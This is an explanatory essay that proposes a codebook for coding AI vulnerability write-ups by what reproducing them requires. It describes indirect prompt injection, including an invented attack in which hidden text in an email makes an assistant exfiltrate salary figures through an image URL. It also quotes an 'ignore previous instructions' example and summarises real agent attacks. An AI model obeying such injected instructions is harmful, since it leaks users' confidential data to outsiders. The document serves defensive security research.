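# Classifying AI vulnerability write-ups by what it takes to reproduce them

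## What is a vulnerability write-up, and what does it mean to code one?

A vulnerability write-up is a public account of a security flaw in a named product, published by the person who found it, the vendor or an advisory database. For AI assistants and agents, a write-up usually describes what the attacker sends, what the assistant then does and what the attacker gains. Coding a write-up means assigning it to predefined categories under written rules, as social scientists do with interviews. The categories here cover what a tester needs to reproduce the flaw: the attacker's position, accounts, tenant configuration, client software, a callback server and elapsed time. No published scheme seems to record all six, so the rules below are a proposal, based on precedents where they exist.

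Companies test AI products with automated scanners. The codes record what it takes to reproduce each flaw, and comparing that with what a scanner has gives some idea of which flaws the scanner could have found.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, process the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any mail or documents the request calls for as one stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model does not distinguish between instructions and data in that stream. It only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate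 for interview, and the model may well follow it.

That is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction sits in content that the system reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes it from direct injection by what the attacker must be able to do. A direct injection requires "query access", meaning the attacker is the main user and types to the model. An indirect one requires "resource control", the power to change a document, web page or message that the model will read at run time. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by the user's role, which is attacker in a direct injection and victim in an indirect one.

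OWASP and NIST classify some prompt injections differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies them by channel, so an injection is indirect if it arrives through an outside source such as a website or a file. NIST classifies them by who the attacker is. A user who uploads his own malicious file would therefore be an indirect injector under OWASP's wording and a direct one under NIST's. The proposed coding follows NIST because the people and accounts a tester has to supply depend first on who the attacker is.

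### An invented attack

Marlow is an invented AI office assistant that a company rents from a cloud vendor. The vendor gives the company a tenant, a separate space in the shared product with its own users, data and settings. The company's administrator has switched on a setting that lets Marlow read employees' mail, which Marlow indexes once a night. An employee, Dana, talks to Marlow in her web browser.

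A stranger sends Dana what looks like a supplier's newsletter. It has an instruction below the visible text, written in white on a white background, a trick that Brodt and colleagues list among the ways to escape a user's attention. The instruction is to find the latest message about salaries when summarising the inbox, and to add an image whose web address contains the figures. The next morning, Dana asks Marlow what came in overnight. Marlow reads the newsletter with the other messages, writes a good summary and puts the image at the bottom. To display the image, Dana's browser requests it from that address, which is on the stranger's server. The server's log now contains the salary figures, and Dana notices at most a broken picture.

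A tester checking for this flaw would need the same kind of server. Security testers call this a callback server, a machine they control that records, and sometimes answers, requests from the target.

### What an endpoint scanner does

An endpoint scanner sends test inputs to a model's or an application's interface and judges the replies automatically. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four of these scanners by hand and found that they share one design. An attacker component supplies prompts, the target model answers, and an evaluator decides whether the attack worked. The scanner itself has three parts: the attacker, the evaluator, and the connection to the target.

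The test input may come from a fixed list of hostile prompts, or a second LLM may write the prompts during the run. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source scanner in which each "probe" tests for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts.

The connection to the target can be simple. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* documentation describes a set-up in which the tester writes a web request template with a placeholder for the prompt, supplies an address and an access key, and names the response field that contains the answer. For multi-turn attacks, the connection also carries a session identifier from one message to the next.

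The judge is either a rule that looks for certain strings in the reply or a model that classifies the text. One of garak's detectors, for a family of jailbreak prompts, searches the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this type of detector catches a single known issue and does not generalise. Judges also make mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand replies by hand, compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts, and found that the worst evaluator was wrong about 37% of the time in detecting successful attacks. They tested tool versions from the second half of 2024, so the figure is out of date, but it is still a reason to be cautious about judges' verdicts.

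Suppose that Marlow's vendor offers a programming interface and a buyer runs a scanner against it from one test account. The scanner can send the salary instruction directly to Marlow. If Marlow complies, it has only given a user something from the user's own mailbox. No stranger sent an email, the test mailbox may be empty, and the program that receives the reply reads text and never loads images. A judge that looks for image links to unfamiliar hosts could still flag the reply, and garak has probes that prompt a target to leak a conversation to a third party's server. A hit would establish part of the flaw, that Marlow will write such a link when its user asks. It would not show whether a stranger can cause this by email or whether Dana's browser would fetch the image.

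### The trouble with a clean scan

Suppose instead that the scan runs several thousand prompts and finds no failures. The buyer shows the report to an auditor or a customer as assurance about Marlow. What has that reader learned?

Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the scanner's results have scientific validity. It explains that a higher pass rate is better, but that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. The log of each run contains the model's parameters and every prompt, reply and score, so an auditor can reconstruct everything the scanner tried. The log does not show what the scanner had no means to try, such as an attack that requires sending an email.

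Public write-ups offer a way around this problem. They are a patchy record of flaws that people have found in products like Marlow, and for each flaw, a coder can ask whether a given scan had what it needed to encounter it. To do this consistently, the coder needs to know what counts as one flaw.

### The unit of coding

The unit proposed here is one reproducible path from attacker input to security effect in one product. In the Marlow case, the input is the email, the effect is that salary figures reach a stranger's server, and the path is every step in between.

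The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, has a usable definition of "security effect". Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability by its negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Getting an assistant to write a rude poem does not appear to meet this definition. Some of what scanners test for, such as the stereotypes and implausible answers in the Giskard scanner's suite, therefore yields no unit unless it leads to a security effect.

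The same rules determine how many catalogue numbers (CVE IDs) a report should get, and they are the nearest precedent for counting. Their main test is whether two flaws are "independently fixable". If they are, each should get its own number. If the numbering authority is unsure, the two should share one. The rules also bar an authority from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. The coding unit is based partly on these rules but differs in a few places, because the coder counts what a tester has to reproduce, whereas the CVE Program counts what a vendor has to repair.

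A chain of flaws shows the difference. Marlow follows instructions in mail from strangers, and Marlow's web client loads images from anywhere. The vendor could repair either fault without touching the other, so an authority that regarded both as vulnerabilities would have grounds to issue two CVE IDs. For coding they are one unit. The tester must have both links in place before any figures leave, and the requirements of the unit are those of the whole chain. Should one link do harm by itself, that shorter path becomes a second unit with codes of its own. (Where the links depend on each other completely the two systems agree. The CVE Program's example is a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs, which counts as one vulnerability.)

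Suppose the same email also works against a rival assistant. Under the CVE rules, the two products should get separate numbers unless they are vulnerable because they share code, in which case they share a number. The coder makes a unit for each product either way, because accounts, tenant settings and clients differ between products, and a scanner could meet the requirements for one and not the other. One discovery in a popular software library might then turn into a dozen units, so units with a common cause should carry a common label for anyone who prefers to count causes.

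Another reason not to count vulnerabilities by CVE ID is that one ID can cover many products. The rules require a single ID when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality and there is no secure way to use it. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in current models. If he is right, a strict reading of the rules could put a large share of recorded AI vulnerabilities under a few CVE IDs.

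Several write-ups of one flaw count as one unit. The coder reads the finder's blog post, the vendor's advisory and the database entry together, because the blog post may name a setting that the advisory leaves out. Rewording the attack to get past a new filter does not create a new unit. Similarly, under CVE Program guidance, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability in itself. But if the vendor stops Marlow's client from loading images and someone then gets the figures out through a calendar invitation, that is a different path and a new unit.

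One write-up may also contain several flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) documents one case. GitHub, acting as numbering authority, reserved a CVE ID for a security advisory on 22 January 2026 and rejected it two days later, saying the advisory covered more than one vulnerability. It advised the applicants, if they agreed, to split the advisory and request a separate ID for each vulnerability. A coder cannot send a write-up back, so the coder splits it, counting one unit for each path from input to effect that the write-up demonstrates. When in doubt, the coder follows the CVE default and keeps a single unit.

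### What "required" means

Write-ups describe what finders did, and finders often use more than they need. Whoever found the Marlow flaw might have used the most expensive licence, two tenants, a program for intercepting web traffic and a commercial callback service. The coder looks for a minimal set of resources sufficient to reproduce the effect. A set is sufficient if a tester with only those resources can reproduce the effect, and minimal if removing any one item makes that impossible.

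The coder considers the items one at a time and removes any that the attack doesn't need. The coder removes the second tenant because any outside mailbox can send the email, and the interception program because it only helped the finder watch the traffic. The expensive licence stays only if Marlow cannot read mail on a cheaper plan. If the write-up doesn't settle that question, the coder records "unknown" rather than "none", because "none" would imply that the attack had been tested on a cheaper plan and worked.

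A flaw can have more than one minimal set, for instance when the hidden instruction works equally well from an outsider's email and from a colleague's shared document. In that case, the coder records the less demanding route that the write-up demonstrates. If neither is plainly less demanding, the coder records both but still counts the flaw once.

The other complication is that the minimum depends on which effect the tester has to reproduce. The rule proposed here is to use the effect the write-up claims. For Marlow, the claim is that a stranger obtains the data, so the tester needs a callback server to show that the figures arrive where the attacker can read them. The browser's developer tools would show the outgoing request and the figures in it, but an attempted request doesn't establish that anyone received them.

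### Finding a flaw, repeating it, using it

A finder, a tester and a criminal would each need different things from the same flaw. Marlow is an invented product, and the details below are also invented, but they show what each person might need.

| | Discovery | Reproduction | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | Unknown at first; the finder tries several | Outsider who can send email | Outsider who can send email |
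| Accounts | Several Marlow accounts and mailboxes | One Marlow account, one outside mailbox | One outside mailbox |
| Tenant configuration | A tenant with settings to switch on and off | A tenant with mail reading switched on | None to supply; the victim's employer has set it up |
| Client software | Web, desktop and phone clients, for comparison | The web client | None to supply; the victim runs it |
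| Callback server | Yes, once the finder suspects a leak | Yes | Yes, preferably one that is hard to trace |
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | One night, for the indexing | At least a night, then until Dana asks |

Discovering a flaw takes a lot of work, mostly because the finder does not know what to look for. Someone who has read the write-up can skip most of that work, so a coder who copied a discovery time of "three weeks" into the time field would make the flaw look far harder to reproduce than it is.

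Reproducing an attack can take more than carrying it out. An attacker may need only a mailbox and a server for an indirect injection. The tester needs those plus a tenant, an account and a client, because the tester must also supply the victim. Testing a direct injection takes no extra accounts, since the attacker and the user are the same person and a tester with one login can play both roles. A scanner with an address and an access key is in the same position.

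An attacker faces obstacles that a tester does not. The email must get past a spam filter, Dana must ask the right sort of question, and nobody must notice. But an attacker can tolerate a low success rate. LLM output varies between runs, so an injection that works once may fail on the second try, and "reproducible" needs some threshold. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires the behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time in reports of third-party prompt injection. That threshold is sensible for a company that has to triage reports, but it would be too strict as a condition for coding. If an injection works one time in ten and the attacker sends it to twenty employees, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. The coder therefore records the success rate where the write-up gives one, and does not discard a flaw because its rate is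 below half.

For questions about scanners, reproduction is the task to code, because a scanner that finds a complete path has also reproduced the effect. If a run lacked any required item, it cannot have found that flaw, however many prompts it sent. Even with every item, it may still have missed the flaw because the test input used the wrong words or the judge misclassified the reply.

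## What do existing schemes and datasets already record?

Two established schemes, CVSS and the Common Criteria, already rate what an attack requires, and several recent surveys sort attacks on AI systems into categories. Each records part of a requirement profile, the set of six codes for the minimum a tester needs to reproduce one flaw. They cover tenant configuration, client software and callback servers the least.

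### What CVSS 4.0 captures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, scores the severity of a vulnerability. The specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, sorts its metrics into Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental groups. The Base group covers characteristics that stay constant over time and across user environments, and includes the exploitability metrics, which come closest to what the coding needs. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five of them, each with two to four possible values. The invented Marlow attack, in which a stranger's email gets salary figures out of Dana's mailbox, is a convenient test of what these metrics capture.

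*Attack vector* describes where the attacker has to be. The values are Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical, which anpa1200's *Quick Reference Cheatsheet* explains as the internet, the same network segment, a shell on the machine itself, and access to the physical device. Marlow's attacker can send email from anywhere, so the value is Network. An employee who types a hostile prompt into Marlow and an outsider who hides one on a web page also get Network, as will almost every attack on a cloud assistant. The metric therefore can't separate query access from resource control, and a tester has to know which applies before setting anything up.

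*Attack complexity* is Low or High. Sysdig explains that it measures the steps an attacker must take to get past existing defences, such as the randomisation of a program's memory layout. If nothing screens Marlow's incoming mail for injected instructions, complexity is Low. The rating doesn't measure how long an attack takes. A Low-complexity attack can still take a night because Marlow indexes mail only once a day.

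CVSS 4.0 added *Attack Requirements*, the closest CVSS metric to a code for tenant configuration. CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements* defines Present to mean that success depends on specific deployment and execution conditions of the vulnerable system. None means that the attacker can expect the exploit to work against all or most instances. Marlow can read the newsletter only if the administrator has enabled mail reading, which points to Present. If nearly every customer has enabled it, a scorer could defend None, so two careful scorers might well disagree. Either way, a tester with a fresh tenant has to find the setting, and neither value identifies it.

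*Privileges required* is None, Low or High, where Low means an ordinary user account and High means an administrator's. The stranger has no Marlow account, so the value is None, but the tester still needs one to act as Dana.

*User interaction* is None, Passive or Active. Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity*, written about the preview of version 4.0, describes Active as a user intentionally interacting with the attacker's payload, for example by enabling macros in a document. Dana only asks for a summary of her mail, so Passive fits better. The metric records that a victim takes part but not which program the victim uses, although Marlow's attack depends on a web client that loads images.

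That gives Network, Low, Present, None and Passive. A second invented flaw could have the same five values. In this one, a stranger sends a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction, Marlow reads invitations only on its premium licence, and the instruction takes effect when the user opens a weekly digest in the desktop program. A tester would need a different licence, a different client and up to a week instead of a night, but couldn't tell that from the CVSS values alone.

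CVSS rates severity and assumes that the victim's system already exists, so this is not really a defect in it. Rapid7 (2023) points out that even defenders should not use a Base score alone to assess risk. A coder can use the attack vector, privileges and attack requirements values as hints about where to look in a write-up, but can't copy them into a requirement profile.

### Effort as a sum of points

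The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. In the evaluation methodology, Common Criteria (2022), an evaluator estimates the "attack potential" that an attacker would need in order to exploit a vulnerability, and compares it with the level that the product is supposed to resist. The levels are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. The estimate depends on five factors:

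- **Elapsed time** covers noticing the potential vulnerability, developing the attack and carrying it out. The steps run from less than a day to more than six months.
- **Specialist expertise** runs from layman through proficient to expert. A further level, "multiple expert", applies where separate steps of an attack need experts in quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.
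- **Knowledge of the target** runs from public information to critical information that only a few individuals at the developer hold.
- **Window of opportunity** describes how much access the attack takes. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred samples.
- **Equipment** is standard if the attacker can readily get it, specialised if it takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke if someone has to make it specially or its price or controlled distribution puts it out of ordinary reach.

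Each level carries points, and the total determines the rating. Common Criteria warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

Several industries have made such adjustments. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes a complete table for products such as hardware security modules and tachographs. (The February 2025 text was a draft that the European Commission had not yet adopted.) The table gives separate points for identification, which is finding and demonstrating an attack, and for exploitation, which is repeating it on another instance of the product. It also counts access to samples as a separate factor.

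The scores below illustrate how the method works. They are judgements about an invented attack, and the table was not designed for a cloud assistant.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | One night | 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 1 | Layman, following instructions | 0 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to samples | One fully operational | 4 | One fully operational | 4 |
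| Equipment | Standard | 1 | Standard | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, in the finder's own tenant | 0 | Moderate, less than a day | 3 |
| Sum | | 9 | | 11 |

The time row follows ENISA's conversion rules. A week counts as 40 hours and a month as 180, so three weeks of work is 120 hours and falls under "up to one month". Unattended hours count as a third of their actual length. If Marlow takes twelve hours to index the mail unattended, that counts as four hours and falls under "up to one day".

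The total is 9 + 11 = 20. Totals from 16 to 24.5 mean that the product resists attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential, which is a generous rating for a product that one email can defeat. This is partly because the table has no zero for the samples factor. The stranger attacks the copy of Marlow that Dana is using and never gets his own, so the score above counts Dana's copy as his sample, which adds four points. Without them the total would be 16, still just inside the same band.

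The larger problem is that the method adds up the factor scores, which a better-fitting table would not change. Common Criteria notes that the factors can often substitute for one another. Expertise or equipment may replace time, for instance, and the evaluator considers the less expensive combination. Adding the scores therefore makes sense for estimating effort. But a scanner that cannot send email can't make up for that by running for a month, so a coder has to check each requirement separately, and a total of 20 doesn't show what the individual requirements are.

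The levels are also too broad for this purpose. A web browser, an outside mailbox and a callback server would all count as standard equipment because an attacker can easily get them, but an endpoint scanner may have none of them.

Tenant configuration is not one of the five factors, but the same methodology covers something similar elsewhere. When evaluators check a developer's own tests, Common Criteria requires the test plan to describe the configuration in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. The plan must also include any automated set-up procedures and state whether they need privileges to run. This is a good precedent for how much detail to record about tenant settings and accounts, although it applies to test plans rather than attacks.

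### Why smartcards separate finding from repeating

The general Common Criteria method has not distinguished identification from exploitation since version 3.1, according to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, the industry document on which ENISA based its hardware table. The smartcard industry kept the distinction too. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains that people who rely on a card's certificate need to know how much effort an attack takes the first time, and how much it takes once somebody has published a script on the internet.

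The document assumes that identification produces a step-by-step script and that a different attacker then uses it. Suppose an attack works by disturbing the chip at the right moment and place. The first attacker may spend weeks looking for that point and may have to reverse-engineer parts of the card. The second reads the timing and location in the script, so the ratings for time, expertise and knowledge can all be lower. In an extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares and includes it in the script, so exploitation gets no points.

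ENISA describes full sharing as the worst case and acknowledges that it won't always happen. Rival criminal organisations have little reason to share their scripts. With public write-ups, the sharing has already happened. A tester who reads one is in much the same position as the second attacker, so the exploitation column is the closest published equivalent to the reproduction task that the proposed coding describes.

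ENISA's scheme differs from a requirement profile in two ways. It adds the columns together because it treats both phases as parts of the complete attack, while a requirement profile leaves out what it took to discover the attack. ENISA's second attacker also targets a card already in use, while a tester has to supply the victim too.

The two ENISA tables also show that the totals mean little outside their own industries. The same judgements about Marlow total 11 points on the smartcard table (6 for identification and 5 for exploitation) instead of 20. On that table, using fewer than ten samples adds no points, and window of opportunity is not a separate factor.

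### How surveys of AI attacks code their cases

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 studies and incidents dated from February 2023 to January 2026 and coded each by the stages of an attack that it went through. They list seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: the attacker's instruction enters the model's input.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the instruction gets the model past its safety training or the developer's restrictions, usually by jailbreaking.
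3. *Reconnaissance*: the injected prompt has the model look for files, tools or other assets it can reach.
4. *Persistence*: the instruction survives beyond a single exchange.
5. *Command and control*: the attacker keeps sending new instructions to the compromised assistant.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. *Action on objective*: the attacker gets what he came for, such as stolen data or a transfer of money.

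For each case, the dataset gives a date, a product category, the target and a short entry for every stage. The entry for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, lists an email as the way in, persistence through stored content that Copilot retrieves, and data theft without a click from the victim. By the paper's stage counts, which are inconsistent in places, 3 cases involved two stages, 11 involved three, 13 involved four and 9 involved five. The paper uses these figures to argue that attacks have become more elaborate, since no attack from 2023 went beyond three stages. It describes the cases as prominent, so they are not a random sample.

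The initial access column is the most useful part for a requirement profile. Entries such as "received email", "calendar invite" and "malicious MCP server" (a server that offers tools to a model) give much more detail about the attacker's position than "Network" does. However, they don't record which accounts the attacker needs. For example, a message in a public Slack channel presumably comes from someone with access to the workspace, but the entry doesn't include that requirement.

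The need for a callback server is harder to infer from this scheme. Marlow's attack would get four stages: an email, an overridden instruction, stored content that Marlow retrieves later, and data theft. Command and control would be blank because the stranger sends no further orders, but the attack fails without a server to receive the figures. Many real entries must also omit a server that the attack needs, since data theft is the most common objective in the dataset and only two of the 36 attacks reached command and control through prompts alone.

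Sometimes the text mentions a requirement that the codes omit. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the attacker could send customer records only to domains on an approved list. Brodt and colleagues mention that an attacker could buy an expired domain from that list for $5. A tester reproducing the attack would need such a domain, or an equivalent set-up. The coded row records a web form, an overridden instruction, retrieval of stored content and stolen customer data, but not the domain.

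*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) codes a larger set of 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 along four dimensions. *Surface* is the part of the system affected, such as its memory or tools. *Boundary* is the interface through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads. *Property* is the security objective the attack violates, and *architecture* is the kind of agent researchers tested the attack on. A study can have several labels on each dimension, and the labels don't record the order of events.

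For Marlow, the boundary label would show that the problem came from outside content, and the property label would show that confidentiality failed. The architecture label would classify Marlow as a single-agent system. A tester couldn't learn from these labels which licence to buy, which settings to change, which client to open or how long to wait.

In their review, Baek and colleagues also examined 22 experimental studies with public code, prompts or other materials, and summarised the attacker assumptions and experimental settings of each. Some requirements could probably be recovered from those summaries. However, a requirement profile has to describe a single attack path that worked, and the review's labels describe whole studies. If a study tries several attacks on several agents, its labels cover all of them, and Baek and colleagues warn that this doesn't imply every combination was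 tested.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives more attention to elapsed time. Chu coded 116 papers by architectural layer and by when the attack takes effect, which may be within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. A fourth class covers attacks that lie in the model's weights or training data, or that have no discrete payload. These classes describe how an attack unfolds, but they don't convert into hours, because "across sessions" could mean ten minutes or ten weeks. Marlow might fall into one of the faster classes despite the overnight wait, because the cross-session class requires a write to the agent's memory and Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the faster class.

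Chu's search also shows why academic surveys are a poor substitute for coding write-ups. It retrieved 1,634 records from four scholarly databases but systematically excluded vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences such as DEF CON. Chu acknowledges this and names two exceptions that came in through citations. The excluded sources likely contain much of the practical detail about accounts and settings.

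### CVE records and GitHub advisories

Advisory databases are another source of cases. A CVE record or a GitHub advisory typically names the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw in a few sentences, and often includes a CVSS vector, which is the list of metric values behind a score. A dataset built from these records starts with the CVSS fields. Those fields don't cover tenants, clients or callback servers, so that information has to come from the description, or from the finder's blog post if the record links to one.

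The databases don't cover all products equally. GitHub's reviewed advisories cover packages from open-source registries, including agent frameworks and many of the connectors that give a model its tools, but not a hosted assistant like Marlow, which has no package. The CVE Program isn't limited to packages, but a record exists only if an authority assigns an ID. A vendor that fixes its own cloud service may see little point in getting one, since customers have nothing to update.

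A dataset drawn from either source will therefore probably lean towards installable software, such as coding assistants and libraries. Reproducing a flaw in those products often requires a local copy but no tenant. The requirements recorded in the dataset would therefore look easier to meet than those drawn from write-ups of enterprise assistants, and a scanner's apparent coverage would depend heavily on which records the coder started from.

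### The precedents against the six fields

The table compares only what each scheme records as a coded field, not any details in the accompanying text. The judgements are part of the proposal and are not taken from any of the sources.

| Precedent | Attacker position | Accounts | Tenant configuration | Client software | Callback server | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 exploitability metrics | Coarse: mostly Network for cloud products | Attacker's privilege level only | Present or None, with no setting named | No | No | No |
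| Common Criteria attack potential | Only as the amount of access | No | No | Only as equipment | Only as equipment | Yes, with discovery included |
| ENISA's smartcard table | Only as the number of samples | No | No | Only as equipment | Only as equipment | Yes, with discovery and repetition apart |
| Brodt and colleagues | Yes, in the initial access entry | No | No | Target product only | Only for continuing control | Persistence, with no duration |
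| Baek and colleagues, four dimensions | Partly, as the boundary crossed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chu | Partly, as the layer attacked | No | No | No | No | Broad classes, with no duration |
| CVE records and GitHub advisories | As in CVSS, where a vector exists | As in CVSS | As in CVSS, plus affected versions | Only if the client is the affected product | No | No |

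## How is each requirement coded?

The proposed codebook has six fields, each with a short list of levels and a test that the coder applies to the attack path. The format comes from Chu, whose coding rules give a test question for six of the seven architectural layers. For example, a paper belongs under memory if the attack has a write step that takes effect at a later read step. Most of the levels are new, and all describe what a tester needs to reproduce the claimed effect.

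### Attacker position

This field covers what the attacker could do before the attack began.

- *User*: the attacker types to the product himself.
- *Member*: the attacker has an account in the victim's tenant and can share a document or post a message there.
- *Outsider*: the attacker has no such account, but the product reads something he wrote, such as an email, a web form or a comment.
- *Host*: the attacker controls a website, software package or tool server that the product loads.
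- *Device*: the attacker can already run programs or change files on the victim's machine.

The coder finds the first piece of attacker input in the path and works out who could have put it there. The stranger who emails Dana a newsletter is an *outsider*. In Chu's list of actors, he would fall under "environment", along with anyone who tampers with the results a tool returns. The codebook splits that class because a tester has to write an email in one case and run a server in the other.

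Positions that the attacker gains along the way don't count. Suppose a web page tricks a coding assistant into running a command, and the page's owner then reads files on the victim's laptop. He is coded as a *host* because he started as one, even though he ends up on the device. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) treats chains of flaws similarly. In its example, a remote attacker uses one flaw to run code as a local user, then a second flaw that only a local user can exploit. The combined score takes its exploitability values from the first flaw. Likewise, in all six fields, the tester doesn't have to bring an item that an earlier step of the attack produces.

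*Device* is narrower than Local in CVSS. FIRST advises scorers to choose Local for a flaw in a program that opens documents, no matter how the malicious document reached the victim. In the proposed coding, a person who emails the document is an *outsider*, because the tester needs a mailbox rather than a login on the victim's machine.

Hidden text on a web page will probably be the most common borderline case. The page's owner is a *host*, while a stranger who comments on the page is an *outsider*. If a finder tests the attack on his own page and remarks that a comment would have worked too, the code is *host*, because he demonstrated the attack as the page's owner. The remark goes in the notes.

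### Accounts

A simple count of logins would hide most of what a tester has to arrange, so this field has four parts.

- *Number*: how many logins the attack needs, including logins to outside services such as mail.
- *Roles*: whether each login belongs to an ordinary user, a guest, a developer or an administrator.
- *Tenants*: whether the logins share a tenant, belong to different tenants or lie outside the product.
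- *Licence*: free, or the name of the paid plan.

The coder lists every login used between the attacker's first input and the effect, then merges any two that a single login could replace. The Marlow attack needs one ordinary Marlow account and one outside mailbox. An attack that exposes one company's data to another needs accounts in two tenants, since a tester should not use a real customer as the victim.

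A free account still counts as a requirement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) excludes from its privileges metric how an attacker obtains credentials, and gives free trial accounts as an example. That makes sense for severity, because anyone can sign up. But a scanner with one access key still lacks a second login, even if one is free.

For paid licences, the coder records the plan's name and ignores its price. ENISA sorts a smartcard attacker's equipment mainly by purchase price, and anything up to €10,000 is standard. One seat on a premium plan would therefore count as standard, even if Marlow can't read mail without it.

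Under the proposed rule, the coder doesn't record an administrator role for setup done before the attacker's first input. For example, only an administrator could have switched on mail reading in Dana's tenant, but a tester who borrows a tenant where it is already on never uses the administrator's login. The coder records the setting itself in the next field. If the attack works only when an administrator opens a poisoned audit log, the coder does record the role.

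### Tenant configuration

- *Default*: a new tenant works as the vendor supplies it.
- *Feature*: someone has to switch on an optional setting.
- *Connector*: someone has to link the product to a separate service, such as a file store or a customer database.
- *Seeded data*: certain records have to exist before the attack begins.

The coder starts from a new tenant as it was when the write-up was published and lists each change that the attack needs. *Default* can't be combined with any other level, though the other levels can occur together. The coder names each item specifically, because a tester can act on "mail reading on" but can't do much with "feature". For a program without a tenant, such as a coding tool on a laptop, the same levels apply to the local installation.

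CVSS is a poor guide here because its readers disagree about configuration. FIRST instructs scorers to assume the system is already in whatever configuration the attack needs, and not to let specific configurations affect the Base metrics. A strict reading of that would change Marlow's likely value for attack requirements from Present to None. In Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, by contrast, a flaw that needs a specific, non-default configuration has higher attack requirements and therefore a lower score. The codebook avoids the dispute by recording the setting itself.

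Seeded data is likely to be the most common borderline case. It covers anything the victim would have had before the attack, if the effect depends on it. A new test mailbox is empty, so the newsletter could work and still leak nothing. The tester has to plant at least one message with invented salary figures, so Marlow's full code is *feature* (mail reading) plus *seeded data* (one message about salaries). The newsletter is not seeded data, because sending it is part of the attack.

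### Client software

- *None*: a program that saves the reply as text is enough.
- *Rendering page*: the attack needs a web page that turns the reply into formatted text, links and images.
- *Logged-in browser*: the attack uses sessions that the victim already has open on other sites.
- *Desktop or coding tool*: the attack needs an installed program that can read local files or run commands.
- *Phone*: the attack needs a mobile app or a function of the phone.

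To apply the test, the coder imagines replacing the client with a program that only saves the reply. If the effect still occurs, the code is *none*. Otherwise, the coder identifies what is missing and chooses the simplest client that supplies it. In the attack on Marlow, the image request is missing, so the code is *rendering page*. If the vendor's servers instead fetched the image while Marlow was writing its answer, the figures would leak no matter which program Dana used, and the code would be *none*.

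The *logged-in browser* level is for attacks that reach the victim's other sessions, such as when a browser assistant reads a hostile web page and then opens the victim's webmail in another tab. Dana is logged in to Marlow in her browser, but the level doesn't apply because the accounts field already records her Marlow login and the attack doesn't touch her other sessions.

The coder also records any action the victim must take in the client, using the CVSS values for user interaction. Marlow's attack keeps the value "passive". An attack that works only if the victim approves a tool call gets "active", because FIRST counts accepting a security warning as active interaction.

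### Callback server

- *None*: the effect occurs without a server of this kind.
- *Logging*: the server only has to record the requests that reach it.
- *Active replies*: the server has to send back something that depends on the request or on how far the attack has got.
- *Permitted domain*: the product contacts only approved addresses, so the server must have one of them.

The coder traces whatever leaves the victim's side and checks whether the attack would still work if the receiving machine only logged what it received and returned an empty page. In Marlow's case the stranger would still get the figures, so the code is *logging*. An attack in which the assistant fetches a new instruction after each step would stall, so its code is *active replies*. *Permitted domain* is assigned in addition to one of these codes, because a server at an approved address still has to log or reply.

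CVSS has no separate metric for whether an attack needs a server. In one of FIRST's examples, a local attacker tricks a privileged program into sending data to a server of the attacker's choice. FIRST scores the attack vector as Network because the attack needs a connection to collect the data. The server affects the score, but readers can't tell from the vector string that the attack needs one.

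The difficult case is a web page that carries the hidden instruction. If every visitor gets the same text, any cheap web host will do, so the position code *host* covers it and the callback code is *none*, unless the attack also sends something back. The case can look like *active replies* because the attacker controls the machine and the assistant requests something from it. Data can also leave without a callback server. If Marlow emails the salary figures to the stranger, his mailbox goes under accounts and the callback code is again *none*.

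### Elapsed time

The time field covers the interval between the arrival of the malicious input and its harmful effect. Chu's time classes cover the same interval, with slightly different levels.

- *One request*: the effect follows from a single message.
- *One conversation*: the attack needs several messages in the same session.
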